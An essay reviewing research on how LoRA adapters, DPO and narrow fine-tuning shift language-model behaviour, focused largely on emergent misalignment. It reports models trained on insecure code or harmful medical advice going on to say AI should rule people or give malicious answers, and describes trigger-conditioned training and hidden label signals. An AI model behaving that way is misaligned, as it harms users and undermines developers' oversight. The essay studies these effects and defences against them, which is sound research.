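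For one task in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without ever labelling an option as risky. They put a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosine similarity between each pair of vectors was almost always close to 1, which means that they pointed in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions, but it used roughly one, even in the passage unrelated to its training.

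The trained model could also identify itself as inclined to take risks, which the data had never taught it to say. On this and two other tasks, a single trained vector did at least as well as the adapters. The researchers suggest that the model already represents the general concept and uses it in many tasks, so pushing it towards the concept affects all of them. These results come from the best-performing layer for each task. On the remaining two tasks, adapters on all layers largely failed to generalise in this way.

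But a shift in one direction doesn't always change behaviour everywhere. In another task, the model had to choose the risky option only when the prompt contained a trigger. Wang and colleagues added one fixed vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was there, and the model behaved correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger when there is one.

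A low-rank update doesn't have to shift activations along only a few directions, either. Attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, score a pair of tokens by the inner product of a query vector q and a key vector k. If adapters change both vectors, the score becomes:

```
(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q·k + q·Δk + Δq·k + Δq·Δk
```

The last three terms depend on both tokens, so the same adapter has different effects in different contexts. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used this in *MetaSteer*, where they trained one set of attention adapters per model with DPO, on preference pairs covering thousands of concepts. They gave the model the desired concept along with each prompt. The adapters then steered text towards concepts absent from training. Although they were trained on written answers, the adapters also changed decisions in games where the model divides money with another player.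 When steered towards emotions such as anger, Llama-3.1-8B scored 20 out of 30 for changing its decisions in the same direction as people do, compared with 14 for an earlier method.

How widely an adapter acts depends a good deal on the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared activations on the first five tokens of random web pages before and after fine-tuning. The average difference revealed a lot about the training data, even though the pages were unrelated to it. An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%.

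The researchers suspect overfitting. If every example concerns cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss, and nothing in the data penalises that push on other topics. They therefore mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Mixing also made one small Llama model learn the intended false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A developer who wants a local change therefore has more reason to include unrelated prompts than to lower the rank. Adapters trained on narrowly harmful examples can even make a model misbehave widely.

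### How much an adapter can learn

Rank might limit how much a model can learn, even if it doesn't determine where behaviour changes. Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. The supervised datasets were Tulu 3, for instruction following, and part of OpenThoughts3, for reasoning. High-rank adapters reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Their loss kept falling after that, but more slowly.

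The best learning rate was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times higher in runs of under 100 steps. An experiment that uses one learning rate for both methods can therefore understate how much LoRA changes a model. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights, even when the attention adapters had slightly more parameters (250 million against 240 million). Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

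Thinking Machines estimate how much capacity a task needs by counting bits of information. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives one score. Because the model wrote the answer itself, only the score provides new information about what earns a reward, and a right-or-wrong score provides about one bit. In one experiment the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives 320,000 bits at most. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the 3 million parameters of a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B leave plenty of room. Rank 1 did match full fine-tuning in these runs. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors, which have even fewer parameters, came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics when trained with reinforcement learning,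 and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gap.

Supervised fine-tuning supplies far more information, because the model learns from every token of an example. The total loss on a first pass through the data is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. A language model's loss is usually around one bit per token, so the limit for a dataset of 73 million tokens is about 73 million bits. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store 80 million bits, so by this estimate rank 16 is just enough to memorise the dataset.

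In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset of this size, consisting of programming questions and answers. After four passes through the data, the model solved 36% of test problems with rank 16, 42% with rank 64 and 50% with rank 256. Full fine-tuning also reached 50% at its best. The bit count gives no reason to expect rank 64 to fall short. One reason for the mismatch is that the bit count estimates how much the weights can hold after very long training, not how easily they learn it. Another is that Thinking Machines measured loss, whereas Biderman and colleagues ran the programs, and a small difference in loss may decide whether a program works. Biderman and colleagues also found that even low ranks could match full fine-tuning on a broad mixture of chat data.

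Learning a new stance on a few political topics probably requires much less information than learning to program. If an adapter fails to change a model's values, the cause is more likely to be the data, the learning rate or the choice of layers than the rank.

### How many bits a preference pair carries

*LoRA Without Regret* did not test DPO, and the counting argument applies to DPO only in part. A label marking which of two answers is better carries at most one bit. If the model has just written both answers, their text adds no information about what people prefer, so the situation resembles reinforcement learning. In that case, the 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs would supply at most 61,000 bits, about a hundredth of what a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could store.

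Answers from other writers also carry information in their text. At one bit per token, a pair of 300-token answers contains up to about 600 bits, so 61,000 pairs contain up to about 37 million bits, which would need rank 7 by the same estimate. DPO learns less than this because it uses the contrast between the two answers, and much of what they have in common cancels out. The true figure for a typical dataset lies between these limits, and nobody seems to have measured it.

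The label can also carry much less than one bit. In the pairs that Bhatia and colleagues wrote to take opposite sides, a single bit determines all 9,453 labels, because either the supporting answers are always chosen or the opposing ones are. The model learns everything else from the texts. That includes the Llama model's loss of neutrality on immigration, which happened even when the labels were swapped. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses the same kind of swap to test whether labels alone can pass hidden signals to a student model.

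DPO can work with a very small adapter. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a DPO run across eight environments for AI agents that learned effectively with a rank-1 adapter, training only 0.02% of the model's parameters. The researchers chose such a small adapter because it could not memorise the details of each environment and would have to learn something that worked in all of them. They expected the low capacity to make the change more general rather than more local.

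### What an adapter leaves alone

Biderman and colleagues also measured what their models lost during this training. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions and answers, then averaged its accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares that average with the best score on code or mathematics.

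| Training data | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | Other tests, LoRA | Other tests, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Raw mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

The adapters have rank 256, except the one behind the 50.9% figure, which has rank 64, and the two kinds of score don't always come from the same checkpoint. The paper's title describes the results for raw code well, but in mathematics the adapters forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning did. The full updates had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than typical adapters, so full fine-tuning doesn't naturally produce a low-rank change. None of these tests measures values, and a model could retain its knowledge of school science while its political views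 changed.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, to equal accuracy with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA still forgot less, so learning less isn't the whole explanation for why adapters forget less. The two methods also changed the weights in different ways.

Their analysis uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions, each with a strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any of the original ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. These became rarer at high ranks, and a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none.

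Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruder dimensions therefore affected ordinary text while contributing little to the new skill. A low-rank update can do this because it concentrates its effect in a few directions.

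LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning can also disappear. At high learning rates, RoBERTa adapters developed many intruder dimensions and caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, with no gain in accuracy. In training on six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning, and low ranks did worst. A developer who repeatedly patches a model with small adapters may therefore do more damage than tests of a single adapter would suggest.

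Later studies disagree about whether LoRA has an advantage. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across many learning rates, using GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For every LoRA checkpoint in the GPT-2 experiments, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The results for Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics also favoured full fine-tuning. Both results depended on full fine-tuning using the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. Liu and colleagues could reproduce Biderman and colleagues' result by comparing each method at the learning rate where it learned best, as Biderman and colleagues had done. But a lower learning rate also makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, so a developer can get that trade-off without an adapter.

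*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a closer match between the methods. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning and a rank-16 adapter learned almost the same number of new answers across four question sets. Full fine-tuning forgot 703 answers in total, and the adapter 705. The adapter covered only the attention layers, so it may not show LoRA at its best.

LoRA seems to disrupt a model less than other methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared it with five of them in 12 settings, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. In one of the other three, the selected LoRA run had an unusually high learning rate and caused the most forgetting of the six methods.

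A more direct measurement is how far training moves the weights. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that LoRA moved them about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning, relative to their original size. The comparison is rough because the LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter model and stopped at step 100, while the full run used a 14-billion-parameter model and continued to step 200. Both runs used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the ratio may not hold for SFT or DPO.

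Verma also tested the models on a mathematics competition, letting them reason at length before answering. Full fine-tuning reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA run in the same size class scored 0.467. Verma attributes the loss to changes in the layers that convert between tokens and vectors, which the adapters could not alter, but left a causal test to future work. The distance the weights move is also an uncertain guide to behaviour, because Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments show that a few concentrated changes can matter more than their number suggests.

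### Whether DPO only adds a steering vector

*D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest version of the claim that fine-tuning shifts activations along few directions. It argues that DPO in effect adds one fixed vector to a model's activations, and that models trained this way "Learn to Behave, not to Believe". If this is right, DPO's effects would be simple and easy to reverse, and they would apply to every prompt.

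The argument starts from the last-layer geometry that Razin and colleagues used to explain likelihood displacement. If h is the final activation vector and e is a token's output embedding (its own fixed vector), then for a chosen token w and a rejected token l:

```
log π(w) − log π(l) = h · (e_w − e_l)
```

DPO therefore pushes h in the direction e_w − e_l. Raina and colleagues also conclude that this direction is nearly the same for all prompts.

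They tested this on Llama-2-7B, trained with β set to 1 on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH. For each new prompt, they subtracted the original model's final activation vector from the trained model's, then averaged these shifts to get one steering vector. The cosine similarity between the individual shifts and the average was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Adding a steering vector to the original model improved its alignment scores up to a point, after which the text got worse. In the reversal test, they subtracted the average vector from the trained model's activations, and its behaviour returned almost to the original model's.

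The mathematical argument is weaker than these measurements. The embedding difference e_w − e_l depends on the pair, so training on a pair where "No" is preferred to "Never" pushes in a different direction from training on one where "Sure" is preferred to "Maybe". As Jafari and colleagues point out, the formula alone doesn't imply a common direction. The formula is also exact only at the token where two answers first differ, because later tokens follow different text. *D-STEER* sometimes treats the average shift and the embedding difference as the same vector, although it defines them differently.

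Nor is this geometry special to DPO. The derivation for SFT is just as short. If the example's next token is y, the two methods push h in these directions:

```
DPO:  e_w − e_l
SFT:  e_y − Σ_k π(k) e_k
```

The sum over the whole vocabulary is the average embedding of the tokens the model currently expects, so both directions are combinations of output embeddings. Pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, so its gradients have this form too. If this form showed that a method teaches behaviour without belief, pretraining could not teach beliefs either, and the model would have none for DPO to leave unchanged. Raina and colleagues report no SFT model for comparison, but Wang and colleagues studied adapters trained on supervised examples, and those also added nearly constant vectors.

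The high cosines don't rule out changes that depend on the prompt. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies outside the common direction, and that part is more than a third as long as the common part. It could contain something important, such as the difference between refusing a dangerous request and answering a harmless one. Raina and colleagues also found that the second-strongest direction among the shifts had less than a tenth of the strength of the first, but the remaining 12% could be spread thinly over many directions. A β of 1 also keeps the model closer to the reference model than the usual 0.1 does, and small changes are the most likely to look like a single shift.

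The reversal test adds less evidence than it seems to, because a model could pass it after either a deep or a shallow reorganisation of the network. If nearly every shift resembles the average shift, subtracting the average must bring the activations close to their original values. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the final activations, so restoring those restores the behaviour, whatever has changed in earlier layers.

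Other measurements suggest that preference training affects some subjects much more than others. *GRAFT* uses 20,439 prompts to compare four models before and after preference training. By one measure, the models' internal representations changed 20 to 46 times more for normative concepts than for factual ones. *GRAFT* also finds that DPO seems to work in fewer dimensions than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which partly supports Raina and colleagues. But adding the same vector to every prompt probably wouldn't produce such a large difference between subjects.

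Jafari and colleagues found that the answer varies with the concept. They compared the average shift their adapters produced for each of 150 concepts with a steering vector computed in the standard way. The two agreed best for changes that affect a whole response, such as switching language or format, and less for changes in how the model frames an argument. This suggests that findings about tone and format may not carry over to values, although some other fixed vector might match the shifts better.

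We can't tell from the geometry whether the model believes anything new. Raina and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a trained model draws new conclusions from a stance it has learned to express. A single direction can in principle have such wide effects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, one vector alone changed both the risks the model chose and how it described itself.

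## Why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes behaviour everywhere

Risk-taking is a general trait, so it isn't very surprising when training a model to take risks affects other kinds of choices. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that much narrower training can also have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the answers mentioned the security holes or expressed any ill intent. The fine-tuned model nevertheless gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) later produced it in other ways, including with reinforcement learning.

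The usual test consists of eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. By this measure, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 5% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

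### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues trained the open model with a rank-32 adapter, so their results didn't show whether the adapter itself made a difference. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same 6,000 examples. Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B, with the same prompt format, batch size and number of steps for both methods. They also trained on 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice and on sound answers to the same questions. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions.

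| Training data | Starting model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Chat | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code | Base | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | Chat | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | Base | 28.5% | 21.3% |
| Sound medical advice | Chat | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Sound medical advice | Base | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Each insecure-code figure combines 3,200 answers from four training runs, while each medical figure uses 800 answers from one run. Control models trained on secure code stayed below 0.5%.

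When the training data was insecure code, the adapter made the chat model misbehave ten times as often as full fine-tuning did. When it was harmful medical advice, both methods produced misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time. So full fine-tuning doesn't always keep a change local, and it is unclear why it did for insecure code.

### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation starts from a "persona direction" in the model's activations, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. When they added this direction to a model without the harmful training, it gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left them at about 22%. The direction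 therefore causes some but not all of the misbehaviour.

They then tested whether pushing a model's activations towards the persona would help it fit the insecure code. In the original chat model, the training loss fell as they pushed further, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. In the fully fine-tuned model the slope was only −0.004, so the persona no longer helped.

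Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to strengthen a general persona that the model already represents, which also affects its other answers. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the separate mechanism, so strengthening the persona is unnecessary. Harmful medical advice is different because a model that has learned to give it is already close to general misbehaviour, whatever the training method. Drake and Eberstadt summarise this as an interaction between the method's capacity and the "distance" from the training task to broad misalignment.

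Some of their other measurements fit this account less well. Secure code also had a slope of −0.37, so most of the benefit of moving along the persona direction isn't specific to insecure code. LoRA fitted the training data more closely than full fine-tuning, with a final loss of 0.16–0.17 compared with 0.20–0.22, which is odd if full fine-tuning had reached a better solution to the task. The adapter's weight changes lined up with the persona direction, but not when the researchers built that direction without their evaluation data.

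The distance part is weaker still. A direct measure of distance hardly separated medical advice from code, so Drake and Eberstadt relied on the size of the loss slope after full fine-tuning. It ranks their four datasets in the same order as the rate of misbehaviour:

| Training data | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
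| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Four items have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into the right order at random, and each result comes from a single training seed. But the ranking is evidence against the simpler explanation that more openly harmful data cause more misbehaviour. In a separate rating, sports advice was the most explicitly harmful of the four, yet its effects spread much less than those of medical advice.

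### How far to trust the contrast

The rates for insecure code are low. In the chat model, 3.4% is about 109 misaligned answers out of 3,200, and 0.3% is about 11. One of the four LoRA runs stayed at 0.12%, the same as its control. The judge's scores can also be misleading at such low rates. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless datasets also counted as misaligned under the usual method. The secure-code controls guard against this problem here, because a general tendency towards false positives should have appeared in them too.

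Learning rates are a more obvious worry. The adapters used a rate of 0.00001 and full fine-tuning used 0.00002, although LoRA usually works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. This should have made the adapters change the model less, so it is unlikely to explain why they changed it more. With both methods at 0.00002 on the same software, LoRA still gave 3.5% misaligned answers in the chat model and full fine-tuning gave 0.1%. Drake and Eberstadt also lowered the rate for full fine-tuning until its training loss matched LoRA's, and misaligned answers remained rare (6 of 800, against 2 of 800 for secure code). At an intermediate rate, there were 7 misaligned answers for insecure code and 1 for secure code, so full fine-tuning on insecure code may have a small effect.

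Models trained on code also tend to reply in code, which could hide misbehaviour. To check this, the researchers had a fully fine-tuned coding model reason before answering. The share of its answers that were coherent prose rose from about a quarter to about nine tenths, and at most 1.8% of the prose answers were misaligned.

The contrast is therefore probably real for Qwen2.5-32B, but there is little sign of it in other models. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every adapter rank tested. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code but misbehaved in only 1.7% of its answers, against 0.5% for the control. GPT-4o did become misaligned after training on insecure code, but OpenAI has not said whether its fine-tuning service updates all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code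 may lie closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but they can't measure that, so their explanation could fit either result.

### Rank

If limited capacity pushes an adapter towards the persona, raising the rank should reduce the misbehaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's single runs, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64.

Cundy (2025), writing for the research group FAR.AI, had already proposed much the same explanation in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, and tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with three runs each. Misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and fell at higher ranks. Both studies found that misalignment spreads less at high ranks, but their results differ at low ranks, perhaps because training progressed further in one than in the other. When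 Drake and Eberstadt lowered the learning rate, their rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no misbehaviour. They accept that their results reflect the amount of training as well as rank, because the rank-64 adapters always reached a lower loss than the rank-1 adapters.

Cundy's results are also noisy. The average rate of misalignment was around 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. Some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, which suggests that limited capacity isn't the only cause. A developer can't safely pick a rank on this evidence or assume that a smaller adapter makes a smaller change.

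### Why training favours the general solution

A model could in principle learn to give harmful medical advice and stay normal on everything else. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for that solution in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They found it only after adding a penalty to the training loss:

```
L = L_SFT(harmful medical advice)
    + λ · KL(trained model, original model; other subjects)
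```

The KL penalty applies only to subjects other than medicine, and λ sets its strength. With the penalty, the model learned to misbehave on medical questions without becoming generally misaligned. The network can therefore represent the narrow behaviour, but training without the penalty doesn't produce it.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the weights. To measure this, they scaled the trained update up and down and recorded the loss at each size. A solution is stable if the loss rises slowly when noise disturbs the weights. If x is the trained update and y is a random update of the same length at right angles to it, the disturbed version is:

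```
x' = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y
```

This turns the update away from the solution without changing its length, and a larger ε turns it further. The general solution was better on both measures. Moving along the general direction also changed the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more than moving along the narrow one did, which suggests that the model already used the general direction widely.

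Misbehaving everywhere fits medical data better than misbehaving only on medical questions, possibly because the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions first, and the SFT loss penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose a general model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.90 on every medical question, for a loss of 0.11. A narrow model gives it 0.95 on the 98% of medical questions it recognises and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its loss is also higher, at 0.14, because the missed 2% contribute almost two thirds of the total.

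The comparison of losses isn't quite fair, since the narrow model had to satisfy a penalty that the general one didn't. Better evidence is that the misbehaviour spread after a little further training without the penalty, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. If the narrow solution had been about as good as the general one, the misbehaviour should have stayed narrow.

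Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to produce the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using different schedules (29, according to the paper's conference abstract). They found no pair of runs in which one had clearly better general alignment than the other at an equal or lower training loss. In most of their other runs, too, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

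That result appears to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's finding that models with higher-rank adapters fitted the data better and misbehaved less. But Zhang and colleagues studied only LoRA, and all the schedules they compared used openly harmful advice, which led to broad misbehaviour under full fine-tuning too. Insecure code may be unusual in that training can find a narrow solution without help.

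### Keeping the change narrow

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the models to learn the customers' tasks and nothing else. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. The table gives simple averages of their results over the four datasets. A good defence lowers the values in the first and last columns and leaves those in the middle column unchanged.

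| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering towards "evil" in training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

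The KL penalty nearly halved what the model learned about the trained subject, partly because Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training examples, where it opposes the behaviour the customer wants. Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to other subjects. The penalty can also block harmless learning. In a task where arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings, ordinary SFT reached 30–38% accuracy, while SFT with the penalty reached 0–1%. The penalty did no harm in a more realistic test, answering questions in Faroese.

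The steering defence adds a vector for "evil" to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less of it into the weights. The defence worked well with SFT but badly with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where accuracy ended between 38% and 66%, compared with 91% without the vector. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea using text instead of a vector, by telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant.

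The researchers got the best overall results by mixing in harmless data, choosing answers to which an aligned model assigned high probability and deliberately misaligned models assigned low probability. They then left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. A generally misaligned model has a high loss on the remaining examples, so including them removes the advantage of the general solution. The misalignment figures for each defence come from single runs, and the researchers had to tune the defences' settings.

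Mixing in data doesn't always work. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues added about 300 helpful, honest and harmless answers while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, but general alignment didn't improve. Giving these answers more weight did improve it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Kaczér and colleagues' 5% came to only about 270 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the different results. Variety may matter more, since Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse alignment dataset.

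They made better use of the original 300 or so examples by changing the loss. Of the seven methods they compared, a KL penalty on these examples and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the best trade-offs, though improving general alignment still somewhat reduced performance on the task. A likely reason the penalty did better than SFT is that it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while SFT uses only the one token in the example.

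Defences that act directly on the persona can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt blocked the persona direction during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers made up 2.0% of coherent prose answers, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction. But when they pushed the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one. This is the opposite of the steering defence, which pushes the model towards the persona during training. Training has to overcome the push away in order to fit the data, so the weights learn more of the persona, and the excess remains when the push ends.

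Inoculation worked better in their LoRA runs on insecure code than it did for Kaczér and colleagues. Presenting each request as a legitimate security exercise cut the chat model's misaligned answers from 4.75% to none in 800. The model also wrote insecure code less often afterwards, so inoculation changed the narrow behaviour as well.

### Whether DPO spreads in the same way

Nearly all of this work uses SFT. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) seems to be the only study that trains comparable models with SFT and DPO on the same narrowly harmful data and then measures how far the harmful behaviour spreads. Puri and Prakash made 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound answers to medical questions, and another 1,000 on finance. SFT trained models to imitate the harmful answers, and DPO trained them to prefer those answers to the sound ones, with β set to 0.1. Both used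 rank-32 adapters.

After SFT, between 1.2% and 8% of the models' answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned. After DPO, none of 800 answers were, so on this test only SFT changed behaviour beyond the training task.

A second test, which complicates the result, measured how often a model gave harmful advice a higher probability per token than sound advice, using 799 new pairs of answers on eight subjects.

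| Model | Training subject | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |

In Llama, DPO changed these preferences more than SFT did, including on subjects outside the training data. This can happen without Llama giving any misaligned answers, because DPO only compares the two answers in a pair. Another model had written both, so Llama's own usual answer could stay more likely than either. SFT trains the model to imitate the harmful text directly, which makes it more likely to write something similar.

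These results don't show that DPO is safe, because they came mostly from single runs of about 60 updates. Longer training, or pairs that the model had written itself, might still produce misaligned answers. Puri and Prakash also trained reward models on the same pairs, using a loss of the same form as DPO's. The reward models never preferred the harmful answer in the 799 test pairs before this training, but preferred it at least 87% of the time afterwards. Learning from comparisons can therefore spread a harmful preference widely. Nobody has yet tested what happens to a language model trained with one of these reward models.

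*The Art of (Mis)alignment* compared four supervised and two preference methods for undoing and restoring the safety training of four models. DPO restored it best. The other preference method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), was the most effective at undoing it, and its loss includes an SFT term for the chosen answer. This gives some indirect support to the idea that imitation does more than comparison to make a model produce harmful text, but the study covers deliberate attacks on safety generally and doesn't isolate how behaviour spreads from a narrow dataset.

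### When a change stays local

The subject of a narrow dataset is a poor guide to where its effects will appear. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misbehaviour carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Training a model on bad medical advice thus tends to worsen its financial advice more than its medical summaries.

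The format of the training data also affects how much misalignment spreads. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Changing the format alone changed the rate of misalignment by about half on average, with more misalignment from the advice format. They also used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the best layer for each combination, though many other layers showed the same trend. Insecure code is far from ordinary conversation on this measure, which may partly explain why training on it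 spreads misalignment so weakly in open models.

These results count against the idea of a single "evil" switch. When Li and colleagues removed the misalignment direction of an insecure-code model from a medical-advice model, the medical model misbehaved more. Harm was not linked to distance in a model instructed to play an evil character. Drake and Eberstadt found that the persona directions from their four datasets only partly overlapped. It is more plausible that fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency, and that how strongly it shows depends on how much a new prompt resembles the training prompts.

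The original model also influences which prompts get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. Training data can cause misalignment without looking harmful. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment from training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture. Zhang and colleagues even found some misalignment after training on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions, though the lowest-rated answers caused more.

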